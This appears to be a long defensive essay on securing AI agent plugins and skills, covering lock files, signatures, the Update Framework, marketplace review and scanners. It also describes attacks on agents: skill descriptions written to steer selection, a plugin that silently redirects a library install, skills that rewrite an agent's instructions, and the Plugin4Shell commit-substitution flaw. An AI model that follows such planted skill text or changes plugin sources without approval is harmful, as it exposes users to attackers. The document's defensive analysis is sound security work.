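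A publisher's unsupported claim about itself was enough to determine most of the choices. But the two skills did the same thing, so this doesn't show that an agent would pass over a visibly better skill for a worse one. The four models, which included GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5, are also weaker than today's best.

In *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) produced a similar effect with subtler wording. Across eight models, the share of requests that went to the attacker's skill rose from 15.2 to 63.5 per cent. Their method had stricter conditions, because the skill had to be installed already and the user had to reuse a prompt that the attacker had published. Human reviewers blocked the manipulation in only 2.9 per cent of their judgments, and five language models acting as inspectors let 82.9 per cent through.

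Agents could rely on better evidence than descriptions, but they seldom look for it unprompted. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, asked coding assistants to install six research programs. Most copies of the programs carried evidence of their origin, such as a digital signature, and in some copies the signature came from the wrong party. In 1,920 trials, the assistants opened this evidence only nine times before installing, and they never verified it. Model size may partly explain this, since 1,200 of the trials used a small model that runs on a laptop. But in a supplementary test, the most capable model verified nothing either.

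An agent's advice on sources is therefore useful, particularly if the user tells it to read the whole plugin and check who published it. But the advice is not independent of the publishers the agent is judging, because much of the agent's evidence is text they wrote.

### 4. The user cannot see the change from the agent's normal behaviour

*When Your Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies* (Abutbul, 2026) describes a demonstration by the company Prompt Security of how ordinary a change of source can look. A developer connects Claude Code to an unofficial marketplace and installs a plugin that offers to manage libraries, the ready-made code that programs build on. The developer then asks the agent to add httpx, a Python library for fetching data from the web. The plugin redirects the install to a source that the attacker controls. The library works, the sample code runs, and the screen shows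 only routine messages, but the developer now has the attacker's version of httpx.

The source of httpx changed without anyone's approval, while the source of the plugin the developer had chosen stayed the same. A check that httpx came from Python's official package index would have stopped the install.

Prompt Security sells protection for AI systems, and it staged the demonstration without measuring how often such an attack would succeed. Abutbul claims there were no visible red flags, but also mentions that an unfamiliar download address might appear among the messages, which an attentive user could have caught.

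Few users seem to be that attentive. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, and an agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. Only 8.6 per cent noticed that something was wrong, and 2.7 per cent identified the attack correctly. Technical experts were often easier to deceive, because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its output. Most of the attacks worked through documents or the agent's memory, and none through a change of source, so the exact percentages may not apply to source changes.

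Attackers also take care to keep malicious skills unnoticed. In Liu's set, 115 of the 157 skills did things that their public descriptions gave no hint of. One barred the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions. *MalSkillBench* (2026) points out that a skill runs during the user's own task, so an agent that collects passwords can appear to be setting up a login.

The premise covers only what a user sees while the agent works. Someone who compared the installed files with the approved ones, or inspected the network traffic, could often find the change.

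### 5. The effect lasts into later sessions

In Abutbul's demonstration, the plugin remained active, so every later request for httpx led to the attacker's version again. The plugin had also changed the project's list of required libraries to keep that version in place, so somebody would have had to correct the list as well as remove the plugin. A colleague who copied the project before then could have received the attacker's version without installing the plugin.

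Some skills make lasting changes to the agent itself. *MalSkillBench* describes two that redefine the agent's identity and goals, one of them with a script that rewrites the agent's instructions. Other damage occurs outside the machine. If a plugin has sent a password to a stranger, the stranger can use that password until its owner changes it, even if the plugin is deleted.

Ordinary software libraries carry largely the same risk, as programmers who use thousands of them may point out. A library also runs with the user's rights, comes from a party the user has chosen to trust, and stays until someone removes it. *Authoring Agent Skills* recommends treating a skill as a software dependency, and most of the malicious skills in *MalSkillBench* are conventional malware packaged as skills. If the five premises are also true of libraries, a silent change of a library's source is dangerous too.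 Many programmers accept this and record the exact version of each library they use. Skill authors mostly do not. Of the 2,871 skills with declared dependencies in Pandey's sample, 2,830 had at least one dependency with no fixed version.

Plugins also carry a risk that libraries lack, because an agent may follow a skill's text as instructions, whereas a package manager ignores a library's documentation. Liu's group labelled 632 flaws in the malicious skills and found 84.2 per cent of them in SKILL.md, in plain language, so a scanner built to inspect code will miss most of these flaws. An enabled plugin also has wider influence than a library because it is active in every session. A library mainly affects the programs that include it, although a malicious one can do more damage when it is installed.

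### Why the agent may propose a source but not choose it

Installing a plugin from a new source gives a third party lasting influence over the agent. A bookkeeper who asks the agent for the month's invoices has not agreed to that, even if the agent already has permission to run install commands. Similarly, an employee's permission to make payments from a firm's bank account does not include permission to add a signatory.

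Even an agent that is an excellent judge of plugins should not approve their sources, because being good at choosing does not give it the authority to decide for the firm. Plugins also influence the agent that would approve them, as the experiment with the review note showed, so one bad plugin could lead the agent to bring in others.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) analyzes the threats and similarly recommends tying the user's trust to the exact content installed and requiring the user's explicit confirmation before an agent's configuration changes.

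The agent does not have to ask about every download, and people would soon stop reading the questions if it did. The approver can settle some choices in advance, such as a fallback marketplace, and can leave automatic updates on for a source already chosen, so that security fixes arrive quickly.

The firm has made no such arrangement for invoice-reader. When the install fails, its agent can still search other marketplaces, read the candidate plugins' files, and report which plugin it would use, who controls that plugin and what the plugin could access. The agent then has to wait for an answer, and the invoices will be late if nobody responds.

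## Pins, hashes and lock files

If the firm approves the plugin its agent proposes, it approves particular files from a particular place. The client can apply that decision later, or on another laptop, only if a record identifies those files exactly. Several common ways of naming a version don't do this, because someone else can change which files the name refers to.

### Four ways to name a version

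| Reference | Example | Who can change what it refers to after approval |
|---|---|---|
| Version label | `1.2.0` in the manifest | The developer, by putting the same label on new files |
| Git branch or tag | `main` or `v1.2.0` | Anyone who can write to the repository |
| Git commit | A hash of 40 characters | Nobody, in practice |
| Content hash | A SHA-256 value computed from the files | Nobody, in practice |

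A version label is the weakest of the four because it affects when Claude Code replaces an installed copy, not which files a new machine receives. If the developer of invoice-reader changes the code but leaves the label at 1.2.0, the firm's old laptop keeps the old files, a new laptop gets the new ones, and both show 1.2.0. The contractor can't fix this by setting his own version in the catalogue entry, because, according to Anthropic, the manifest's version overrides it. For some plugins, including those from a marketplace hosted on claude.ai, an unchanged label doesn't prevent updates.

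A branch is a name for the latest commit in a line of work, so it moves whenever someone adds code. A tag is supposed to stay in place, but anyone with sufficient repository permissions can move it. Red Hat (2026) warns that one malicious commit left on the default branch reaches everyone who installs afterwards. Specifying a commit in the catalogue entry can prevent this.

Git computes a commit's hash from the files and their recorded history, so different files produce a different hash. Git normally uses SHA-1, an old hash function for which researchers have constructed two different files with the same hash. Git now detects the known method, but a separate SHA-256 hash avoids the weakness and also works for zip files and npm packages, which have no commit. To compute one hash for a whole plugin, a program can hash each file, list the hashes beside the file names in a fixed order, and hash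 the list. Adding, removing or editing any file then changes the final hash.

A commit hash in the team-tools catalogue protects the firm if the developer later changes the code, but the contractor can replace that hash whenever he edits the entry. To be protected from both, the firm needs its own copy of the approved values in a file that neither of them can edit. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the file either, because it could then approve its own choices.

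### Verified installation

With such a record, a client can check an install in five steps:

1. **Resolve.** The client works out which repository and commit the plugin's name leads to. If these differ from the approved record, it stops.
2. **Fetch.** It downloads the files to a folder from which nothing runs.
3. **Compute.** It establishes which commit it has received and computes the content hash, including anything the catalogue entry adds to the plugin.
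4. **Compare.** It checks the computed values against the approved ones.
5. **Load.** If every value matches, it makes the plugin available to the agent. Otherwise it discards the download, keeps the last approved copy and reports the mismatch.

In the third step, the client has to compute the hash from the files on the disk. If it copies the expected hash from the catalogue into its log instead, it will always find a match, whatever it downloaded.

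A source that is a command doesn't fit this order, because the command runs with the user's rights before the comparison can reject the files it produces.

An update needs the same steps, with a newly approved commit and hash in the record. The client should also repeat the comparison before each load, because another plugin or the agent can edit the stored copy without an update. Some clients don't make a copy. GitHub explains that Copilot's command-line client reads plugins in a local marketplace directly from their folder, so an edit takes effect at the next session without an update command. Claude Code does the same when its marketplace is a local folder.

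### Plugin4Shell

In September 2026 AIR disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw in the agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI (Google's command-line agent). Each agent read the pinned commit from the catalogue and asked git for it, but didn't check that the commit it received was the pinned one.

The request was ambiguous because git accepts names as well as hashes. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make it point to different code, which the client then installed as if it were the pinned commit. Gemini CLI made its request differently, but with the same result. According to coverage of AIR's findings, the remedy is to use git to check which commit is in the folder after the checkout (the step that puts a commit's files there) and to abort unless it matches the pin.

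The attacker had to control the plugin's repository, which could be true of a dishonest author, a new owner or someone who had stolen access. A pin is supposed to protect against these people. Careful review of the plugin would not have prevented the attack, because the reviewed commit was harmless and the catalogue listed it correctly.

Automatic updates also put machines that already had the plugin at risk. Help Net Security quotes AIR as saying that the same unchecked step runs again during background updates. When a marketplace moved its pin to a newer commit, the substituted code could arrive without any action by the user, which is why AIR calls the flaw "zero-click".

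AIR describes background updating as the default in Claude Code and Codex. The documentation only partly supports this, because Claude Code leaves automatic updates off for most third-party marketplaces and OpenAI does not state a default for Codex. For Copilot's command-line client, GitHub turns on automatic updates for its built-in marketplace and lets users turn them on for others. A first install was exposed regardless of these settings.

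AIR found the flaw in May 2026, built working exploits against all four agents, and reported it to the vendors in June. The table lists their responses.

| Agent | Fix | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, released 16 June | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR on 17 June |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0 | OpenAI listed the new check in its changelog, and AIR verified it on 12 August |
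| GitHub Copilot | None in the public changelog by 27 September | GitHub pointed to a restriction on its own hosting platform |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google said on 4 August that it had deprecated the product |

AIR sells a plugin marketplace that it says was not affected, so it had a commercial interest in the story. But the Codex changelog independently confirms the central point in an entry called "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts". Anthropic's notes for version 2.1.179 list nine changes and do not mention the fix, so the evidence for that version number is AIR's account of what Anthropic confirmed.

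GitHub and AIR disagree about how far Copilot users are exposed. According to the Italian technology site ilsoftware.it, GitHub replied that its platform prevents anyone from creating branches or tags that imitate commit hashes. AIR accepts this but objects that Copilot also installs plugins from other hosts, and that Bitbucket and self-hosted git servers allow such names. GitHub's documentation supports the point about other hosts. Its instructions for adding marketplaces include a GitLab example, and according to its command reference, Copilot accepts any git address as a plugin source.

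The restriction therefore protects plugins stored on GitHub, but not everything Copilot can install. Invoice-reader would have been safe from this trick as long as its catalogue entry pointed to GitHub. In October 2026, the GitHub command reference still described commit pins as "immune to force-pushes or tag/branch moves". Those changes don't affect the hash itself, but users are protected only if the client checks what it received against the hash.

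Until Copilot has a fix, its users can reduce their exposure by installing plugins only from GitHub repositories. AIR notes that a marketplace could impose the same limit, but only by excluding hosts that the agents officially support. The limit also wouldn't protect Gemini CLI, whose variant of the flaw doesn't depend on those names.

Google advises Gemini CLI users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity. Help Net Security reports that Antigravity was built without the pinning system that the attack relies on. This removes the flaw, but an organisation that depended on pins would need another way to keep a plugin at a specific version.

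Administrators could easily have missed the flaw. The Hacker News reported on 18 September that it had no CVE number, the public identifier that many security tools use to find vulnerable software, and that no vendor had published an advisory. An organisation that relies on those tools has to check its client versions itself. Updating the client doesn't prove that earlier installs were clean. An administrator can compare the stored files with the pinned commit, or remove the plugins and reinstall them with a corrected client.

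### A lock-file entry for invoice-reader

A lock file gives the client the record it needs for the comparison. The entry below is an invented example with shortened hashes.

```json
{
  "name": "invoice-reader",
  "marketplace": "team-tools",
  "catalogue": "GitHub: example-contractor/team-tools",
  "source": "GitHub: example-developer/invoice-reader",
  "owner_id": 5550142,
  "repository_id": 55501987,
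  "version": "1.2.0",
  "commit": "4b7e...c19a",
  "content_sha256": "9f2c...e041",
  "remote_servers": ["currency-rates"],
  "approved_by": "owner of the firm",
  "approved_on": "2026-11-02"
}
```

The two ID fields hold the numbers that GitHub assigns to each account and repository. These numbers stay the same after a rename, so a different number at the same address can reveal that someone else now controls it. The content hash covers the plugin as the client will run it, including anything the catalogue entry adds.

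A change of source usually breaks several fields at once, and the combination gives the approver a good idea of what happened.

| Event | Fields that no longer match |
|---|---|
| The agent installs a stranger's invoice-reader from another marketplace on GitHub | Marketplace, catalogue, source, both IDs, commit, content hash |
| The contractor points the catalogue entry to a stranger's repository on GitHub | Source, both IDs, commit, content hash |
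| A stranger claims the developer's old account name and publishes different code at the old address | Both IDs, commit, content hash |
| The developer transfers the repository to another account, with the same files | Source, owner ID |
| The contractor adds a hook through the catalogue entry | Content hash |
| The developer publishes a new version | Version, commit, content hash |
| The developer gives a successor the password to her account | None |
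| A new operator takes over the currency-rates server at the same address | None |

When the contractor adds a hook, the commit still matches because the developer's repository hasn't changed, so a client that compared only commits would load the hook. A stranger who claims the old address could first publish an exact copy of the developer's repository. The commit and content hash would then match, and only the IDs would differ.

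The entry can't show whether an update is good or hostile. The same fields stop matching whether the developer fixes a bug or a thief uses her account to add malicious code. The mismatch only blocks the new version until someone has looked at it. In the last two rows there is no mismatch, although a new party has gained control of the plugin or of a service it uses.

Current plugin formats give an approver little of this record. GitHub's list of allowed fields for an Agent Plugins 1.0 manifest includes a version and a repository address, but no content hash. Adding a hash to the manifest would help little, because the plugin's author writes the manifest and could change the hash along with the code.

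### Seal, a proposed lock file for plugins

Programmers already use lock files for ordinary libraries, such as npm's `package-lock.json` and Go's `go.sum`. samy-blog's *Your AI Agent's Plugins Are Not Verified. Seal Fixes That* proposes the same for agent plugins. After a user has reviewed a plugin, a file called `seal.json` records the SHA-256 hash of each of the plugin's files. Before loading the plugin, the agent's client hashes the files again and flags or blocks any difference, including an added or missing file.

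Seal needs no signing keys or central service. The team keeps `seal.json` in the project's repository, where colleagues can review changes to it like any other change. The design isn't tied to one agent, so colleagues using Codex and Claude Code could check their plugins against the same file. The specification includes canonicalisation rules, which make the same file produce the same hash on different machines. Without them, harmless differences can cause false alarms, such as when git on Windows changes line endings.

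Seal would have exposed the substituted code in Plugin4Shell if the user had computed the hashes in `seal.json` from the copy that the reviewer read. A user who computed them from the files that the unpatched client delivered would have recorded the attacker's code as approved.

As the post describes it, Seal checks the files but not who supplies them. If a stranger acquires the developer's repository, Seal reports nothing until the files change, and then it reports the same kind of mismatch as for a routine update. With source fields like those in the invoice-reader entry, the approver would see that the update comes from someone new.

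Seal is still a proposal. samy-blog names Claude Code, Codex and others as agents that could implement it, and the blog's author was still working on a separate tool for teams that don't want to wait. Keeping `seal.json` in the project's repository is also a weakness if the agent can commit changes there without review, because it could replace both the plugin and the hashes.

### The limits of pinning

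A pin proves that two sets of files are the same, but it does not show that either is safe. It would not have stopped the ClawHavoc skills, which were already malicious when users approved them. samy-blog acknowledges this limit and leaves the first review to the user. A matching hash also does not show who wrote the files, which requires a signature.

The pin also covers only what the client has hashed. AIR's test skill, which sent agents to a web page that AIR later replaced, would have passed every comparison because the skill's files stayed the same. According to Anthropic, a Claude Code plugin's manifest can give the web address of an MCP bundle, a packaged server that the client downloads separately. The commit then fixes the address but not the program. A stricter client could also record a hash for the bundle and for each plugin that invoice-reader depends on. It cannot do this for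 a remote MCP server, because the server's answers are supposed to vary and its code never reaches the user's machine.

Pinning can also delay security fixes. On 17 November 2026 the OpenJDK project fixed Java4Shell, a flaw that let attackers run code on some Java web servers without logging in. GitLab's *Java4Shell* (2026) gives instructions for updating containers, which package a program with the software it needs. If a container's configuration uses a floating tag, a name that moves to newer versions, the administrator can get the latest Java by rebuilding the container, but a pinned tag has to be found and changed first.

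A floating tag didn't guarantee the fix either. Two days after the release, one of the Java images that GitLab lists still lacked it, so administrators who rebuilt that day remained vulnerable and needed a temporary workaround. Pinning also helps during an attack. A machine that stayed on an approved commit during the November attacks on GitHub repositories didn't pick up the malicious code.

The firm can keep that protection without running old code indefinitely if someone follows the developer's security notices and promptly approves a new commit when a fix appears. Otherwise the client will keep verifying and loading the vulnerable version of invoice-reader.

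## Publisher identity, signatures and marketplace review

A content hash can show that a new version of invoice-reader differs from the one the firm approved. The firm also needs to know who published the version, how it was built and whether anyone has judged it safe. These questions are independent, since even a well-known developer can publish harmful code.

| Question | Mechanisms that help answer it | What a good answer leaves open |
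|---|---|---|
| Who published it? | Signatures, public logs, reserved names | Whether the publisher is honest |
| How was it built? | Build provenance | Whether the original code is harmful |
| Has anyone judged it safe? | Human review, automated scanning | What the reviewer or scanner missed |

A signed, well-built and reviewed version may still be out of date. The Update Framework, a design for securely distributing software, addresses this.

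Agent plugins rarely come with any of this evidence. When Bhardwaj surveyed the field in early 2026, OpenClaw's marketplace required no formal review, signature or declaration of capabilities before publication.

### Signatures and a remembered key

A developer who signs a plugin has a private key, which she keeps secret, and a linked public key, which anyone may have. Her signing program computes a hash of the plugin and uses the private key to produce a signature from that hash. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the files, but nobody can produce a valid signature for different files without the private key.

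A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the plugin. This is useful only if the firm knows which key to expect. An authority can check the developer's identity and issue a certificate for her key. In a simpler method, called key continuity, the client records the public key when the firm first approves invoice-reader. If a later version has no signature, or one from another key, the client stops. Android applies a similar rule to apps, accepting an update only if it is signed with the same key or a successor that the old key has endorsed.

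Continuity shows that whoever signed version 1.2.0 also signed version 1.3.0. This is most of what the firm needs to detect a change of source, and the firm doesn't have to know the developer's legal name.

A stranger who claims the developer's abandoned GitHub account name gets her old address but not her private key, so the client would stop. It would also stop if a thief broke into her GitHub account, provided she kept the key elsewhere, such as on a hardware token. If she had stored the key on GitHub to sign releases automatically, the thief might be able to sign them too.

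A successor who signs with his own key correctly triggers the check too, because a handover is a change of source. But the client cannot distinguish this from a developer who has lost her key and signs with a new one, so the firm would have to confirm the new key with her by another route, such as a phone call.

The client has to verify a plugin's signature itself and not leave this to the agent. In Shan's trials, coding assistants never verified a signature before installing a program.

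### Sigstore and public logs

Many developers find it hard to keep a private key safe for years. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, avoids this problem by using a new key for each signature. The developer logs in through an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links the account to the new key. She signs the plugin, Sigstore records the signature in a public log, and her software discards the key. The client later checks that the certificate names the expected account and that the signature was logged while the certificate was valid.

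An automated release process can sign in the same way. For a process that runs on GitHub, the certificate contains the repository's address and the GitHub ID numbers of the repository and its owner. A stranger who claims the old account name can obtain a valid certificate with the same address but different ID numbers, so the client has to compare both.

The log is a transparency log, so its operator can add entries but can't alter or remove old ones without detection. It arranges the entries in a Merkle tree, in which each hash is computed from the two hashes below it, up to a single hash at the top. To prove that a signature is in a log of a billion entries, the operator needs to supply only about thirty hashes. Outsiders who keep earlier copies of the top hash can check that the operator has only added entries since then.

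Logging makes it difficult to publish a bad release secretly, though it doesn't prevent the release. In the November attacks on GitHub, the attackers restored one project's files after about 50 seconds. If users' clients had accepted only logged signatures, the attackers would have had to leave a permanent log entry to reach those users. The developer of invoice-reader could watch the log for releases under her identity that she didn't make. If nobody watches the log, the entry is useful only in a later investigation.

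### Build provenance

Invoice-reader comes straight from a git repository, so its commit already identifies the code. If the developer also offers the plugin as a zip file or an npm package, users can't tell from the package which code went into it.

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a framework for proving that link. The system that builds the package produces a statement listing the package's hash, the repository and commit it started from, and the process it ran. Bhardwaj describes four levels of assurance, as in SLSA's original draft. Since version 1.0, the part of SLSA that deals with builds has had three:

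- At level 1, the statement exists, but it may be unsigned and easy to forge.
- At level 2, a hosted build service produces and signs it, so the developer can't simply write her own.
- At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key out of reach of the code it is building.

Suppose an attacker steals the token a developer uses to upload releases and publishes a zip file made on his own computer. He can't produce a level 2 statement linking that file to the developer's repository, so a client that requires one would refuse it. If he instead adds malicious code to the repository and lets the normal build run, the statement will be valid and will correctly name the malicious commit as the package's source. That helps investigators but doesn't protect the first users.

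### The Update Framework

A signature stays valid even after the signed version is found to be dangerous, so someone who controls a download server can offer last year's version of invoice-reader, with a flaw the developer has since fixed, and it will still pass the signature check. The Update Framework (TUF) prevents this by also requiring signatures on short files that describe the state of the whole repository, and it divides the signing among four roles. The expiry times below are ones the contractor might choose for team-tools.

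| Role | What it signs | Expires after |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys for every role, and how many must sign | 1 year |
| Targets | The size and hash of each plugin file | 3 months |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | 1 week |
| Timestamp | The version of the latest snapshot | 1 day |

The targets role can delegate part of its work. For example, the contractor could let the developer's key sign only for invoice-reader, so someone who stole that key could not replace the firm's other plugins.

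Each role has a threshold, the number of different keys that must sign. For the root role the contractor might require two keys out of three and store them offline in separate places. If each key had a 5 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others, the chance of losing at least two would be:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007

That is 0.7 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single key. The benefit mostly disappears if all three keys are on the contractor's laptop.

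When a client looks for an update, it works from the root role towards the plugin:

1. It starts from a root file it already trusts and checks any newer ones in order. Enough of the old keys and enough of the new keys must have signed each replacement.
2. It fetches the timestamp file and rejects it if it has expired or has a lower version number than the last one.
3. It fetches the snapshot that the timestamp names and checks that no targets file has gone back to an earlier version.
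4. It fetches the targets files in exactly the versions that the snapshot lists.
5. It downloads the plugin and checks its size and hash.

If a server goes back to an old version, the client detects this from the version number. A server can also keep sending yesterday's correctly signed files so that the client misses a security fix, but the timestamp expires after a day and the client then reports a problem. The snapshot prevents mismatched versions, such as a new invoice-reader with an old, vulnerable copy of a plugin it depends on.

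A new laptop has less protection because it has no earlier version numbers to compare against. It relies on the expiry dates, so an attacker could give it files up to a day old.

TUF also needs constant maintenance. If the contractor's automatic job fails to renew the timestamp, every client stops updating the next day. A large registry can justify that work more easily than a contractor with one small marketplace.

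### After a takeover of invoice-reader

The table assumes that the developer also releases invoice-reader as a zip file and the firm's client has recorded the expected key, account and ID numbers. In the first and last rows, the developer keeps her own signing key off GitHub. In the last row, the thief also lacks the contractor's keys.

| Check | A stranger claims the old account name | A thief pushes bad code and runs the normal release | A thief uploads a zip file built elsewhere | A thief serves an old version with a known flaw |
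|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered signing key | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Misses it |
| Sigstore signature from the release process | Stops it if the client compares ID numbers | Misses it, but leaves a public record | Stops it | Misses it |
| Build provenance | Stops it if the client compares ID numbers | Misses it, but names the commit | Stops it | Misses it |
| The Update Framework | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it on machines that have seen a newer version |

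None of these checks would detect the change if the developer gave a successor both her account and her keys. The firm would find out only if she or the successor told it.

### Official-looking names

Without signatures, users mostly judge a publisher by name, so a marketplace has to control who can use which names. According to Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace*, Claude Code reserves sixteen marketplace names, including `claude-plugins-official` and `healthcare`, and blocks imitations such as `official-claude-plugins`. Since version 2.1.205, the client has repeated the check every time it loads a marketplace. Earlier versions kept loading a marketplace that was registered before its name became reserved.

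According to Anthropic, the validation command accepts the exact official marketplace names, so an author can prepare a catalogue under one of them without any warning. Claude Code refuses the name only when someone tries to add the marketplace. Plugin names have weaker protection. The validation command rejects a plugin whose name passes as one of Anthropic's own, but Anthropic says that Claude Code "still installs and loads" it.

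Reserved names protect Anthropic's identity but not the contractor's, so anyone can publish another marketplace called team-tools. A user can register only one marketplace under each name, and Anthropic says that adding a second replaces the first. If the firm's agent added a stranger's team-tools while looking for a missing plugin, `invoice-reader@team-tools` could refer to the stranger's catalogue. A client would detect this change if it had stored the contractor's key, but not if it only compared names.

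ClawHub did not fully enforce its naming rule for plugins. A plugin's name can begin with an owner's name, as in `@openclaw/whatsapp`, which suggests that OpenClaw published it. eSecurity Planet's *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* quotes researchers at Manifold Security, who found such a prefix on 557 of the catalogue's 1,508 plugins. Of these, 23 used `@openclaw/` or `@clawhub/` but belonged to unrelated accounts, and all 23 could execute code.

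The fullest account of the case is HEAL Security's *23 ClawHub Plugins Abuse Official Org Scopes*, a repost of an article by Cyber Security News. Fifteen accounts published the 23 plugins, and two of those accounts published ten of them. One plugin was called `@openclaw/security-gate`, and others handled payments or ran git commands on the user's machine. Manifold reviewed the plugins by hand and found no malicious code. Some publishers may have used the OpenClaw name only to show that their plugin worked with OpenClaw. But users who installed one because they trusted OpenClaw had given a stranger the ability to send them updates.

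Manifold reported the problem on 17 June 2026, and within two days ClawHub had unlisted all 23 plugins and created a process for disputing names. ClawHub's publishing guidelines already restricted these prefixes to their owners, but according to Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps*, it had not applied this restriction to every package already published. A registry that introduces such a rule also has to apply it to its existing catalogue, as Claude Code now does when it loads a marketplace.

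### The Trust Manifest

*AI Catalog*, a draft specification for listing plugins, MCP servers and other AI components, offers a more general way to identify a publisher. A catalogue entry may include a Trust Manifest, a separate block of data that can hold the publisher's signature, evidence of origin and certificates from auditors. Adding this block does not change the plugin's own files. The draft also maps its format to Claude Code's plugin marketplaces, so the contractor could in principle describe team-tools this way.

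The manifest must give an identity that matches the identifier of the catalogue entry, and a client must reject the manifest if the two differ. This prevents someone from copying a respected plugin's manifest into the entry for another plugin. The client puts the manifest into a standard form, finds the public key through the stated identity, for example at a web address, and uses the key to verify the signature.

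The signature covers only the manifest, so the contractor could change the download address in the catalogue entry without breaking the developer's signature. If the manifest also contained a hash of the plugin, a client following the draft would reject a file that didn't match. But both the hash and the manifest are optional. If clients accept entries without a manifest, the contractor can remove it and point the entry anywhere. To prevent this, a client would have to record that invoice-reader used to have a signed manifest and refuse a version without one.

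A change in who controls the identity is harder to detect. If the developer's identity is an address on her own website and she lets the domain lapse, a stranger can buy it and publish a new key there. The stranger's manifest then passes verification, because the draft's steps don't include comparing its key with the previous version's key. Adding this check for key continuity would close the gap.

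The draft leaves verification to each client, and a catalogue can omit all of this information and still conform. This makes the format easy to adopt, but an approver can't assume that anyone has checked the publishers in a catalogue that uses it.

### Review by people

Signatures and manifests don't show whether a plugin is safe, so someone has to check what it does. Cursor's *Marketplace security* says that the company manually reviews every plugin before listing it, and every update. New code in a plugin's repository doesn't reach the marketplace until Cursor approves it. All plugins must be open source and contain no binaries (compiled programs that a reviewer can't easily read). If Cursor decides that a plugin is a risk, it removes it from the marketplace while the author resolves the problem.

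Cursor's review of plugin updates before release offers good protection against a takeover, compared with the other arrangements that agent marketplaces use today. If an attacker pushed malicious code to invoice-reader's repository, users would keep getting the old version while the code waited for review. An attack that lasted only minutes, like many of those in November, would probably be over before anyone at Cursor looked at the code. The review also delays urgent security fixes.

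Cursor doesn't say whether its reviewers check for a new owner or what they do about remote MCP servers. It publishes no figures on how many harmful plugins they have caught or missed. It tells users that they install plugins at their own risk and recommends that they read the source code. Cursor's approval is useful evidence for the firm's decision but can't replace it, since Cursor has no authority to choose the firm's suppliers.

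Manual review is also hard to scale. In May 2026, Cursor described its marketplace as the work of a small group of trusted partners. But ClawHub listed more than 64,000 skills according to *MalSkillBench*, and a small team could not reread them all after every update.

### Automated scanning and SkillFortify

Large registries therefore use scanners, but tests in 2026 showed that a clean verdict from most of them is weak evidence that a skill is safe. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine scanners in twelve configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 of ClawHub's most downloaded skills, which it treated as benign. The configurations caught between 8.7 and 98.4 per cent of the malicious skills. The one that caught the most missed 64, but it also flagged 937 of the popular skills.

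A clean verdict multiplies the odds that a skill is malicious by the share of malicious skills the scanner passes, divided by the share of benign skills it passes. This factor is about 0.02 for the best configuration, so a clean verdict lowers the odds by about 98%. For the antivirus service VirusTotal it is 0.78, which lowers the odds by only 22%. For the weakest scanner it is 1.16, so a clean verdict slightly raises the odds that a skill is malicious.

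Most of the malicious skills in the test were generated for it. VirusTotal caught 21.6 per cent of the full set but 87.9 per cent of the 703 skills from real attacks found on ClawHub, most of which belonged to a few similar campaigns. ClawHub began using VirusTotal and another scanner, ClawScan, after the attacks of early 2026. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills there between February and May that the marketplace had not blocked. These five cases show that the screening was incomplete, but they don't give a failure rate.

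A scanner also can't verify a publisher's identity. ClawHub's scanner passed 17 of the 23 plugins with misleading names, including `@openclaw/security-gate`. Manifold found no malicious code in them, so those verdicts may have been correct, but the plugins didn't come from OpenClaw.

Bhardwaj wants to replace pattern-based scanning with proof. His tool, SkillFortify, analyses a skill before it runs and checks whether it could exceed its declared capabilities. If the tool reports a skill as safe, a theorem guarantees that the skill won't exceed those capabilities, provided that his model of skills is accurate. But a skill can still do harm using only the capabilities it declares. For example, invoice-reader could report false bank account numbers.

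Bhardwaj tested the tool on 270 malicious and 270 benign skills. He reports no false alarms and an F1 score of 96.15 per cent, a measure that combines the share of alarms that are correct (precision, here 1) with the share of malicious skills caught (recall). The recall follows from these two figures:

recall = F1 / (2 − F1) = 0.9615 / 1.0385 ≈ 0.926

The tool caught 250 of the malicious skills and missed 20. It raised no false alarms, which is encouraging, but the test included only 270 benign skills, so the true rate could still be about 1 per cent. On a registry the size of ClawHub, that would mean hundreds of false alarms. *MalSkillBench* did not include SkillFortify, so SkillFortify's results can't be compared directly with those of the other scanners.

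Bhardwaj's evaluation gives limited support to the formal approach itself. One of its more advanced parts, which traces how information flows through a skill, caught nothing that pattern matching had missed. The theorem may still be valuable as a guarantee about access, but most of the measured success could come from pattern matching, the kind of technique he criticises in other tools.

SkillFortify doesn't verify publishers, because Bhardwaj has postponed signing to a second version. It calculates a trust score from a skill's origin, behaviour, community and history, and lowers the score of skills that nobody maintains, which could warn users about abandoned repositories. But the score would have to reset when the owner changes, or the new owner would inherit the original developer's reputation.

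### The case against signing

Some developers object that signing favours large publishers. Cost no longer supports that objection, since Sigstore is free and a remembered key needs no certificate. But the other arrangements do tend to help established companies. Cursor starts with partners it trusts, Claude Code reserves names for Anthropic, and a solo developer can't easily find three independent people to hold TUF keys. Approvers may also prefer a famous company's signature to an unknown developer's, even if the unknown developer's plugin is better.

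If a developer signs with her email address through Sigstore, the public log keeps the address permanently. A developer who publishes under a pseudonym may reasonably refuse to do this, and can use a separate account or a long-lived key instead.

The objection is weaker if clients use signatures to detect when a different party signs a plugin, rather than to rank publishers. A remembered key protects invoice-reader's developer as well as it would protect Microsoft, and the firm can trust her because its contractor recommended her. A marketplace that displayed signed plugins more prominently, or treated "signed" as "safe", would lose this neutrality.

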